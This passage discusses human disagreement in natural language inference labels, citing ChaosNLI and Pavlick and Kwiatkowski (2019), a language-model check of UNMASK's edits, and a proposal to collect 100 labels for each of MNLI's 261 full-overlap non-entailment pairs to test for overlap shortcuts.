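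Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that disagreement often persists when researchers collect more ratings or vary the context they give. ChaosNLI, a dataset of pairs on which people disagree, has 100 labels for each pair, and the labels for some pairs are split almost evenly. Ravuru and Srivastava used it to choose the language model that checks UNMASK's edits. The model they chose, Qwen3-32B, matched the majority's judgement 80.3% of the time, so even an automatic check of the labels is least reliable on the pairs people disagree about, which most need checking.

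The important cases for overlap are full-overlap pairs labelled non-entailment for which a model predicts entailment. Such a prediction is weak evidence of a shortcut if 45 of 100 people would also choose entailment. If only two would, something other than human disagreement must explain the error. Collecting 100 labels for each of the 261 full-overlap non-entailments in MNLI's training set would take only 26,100 judgements.
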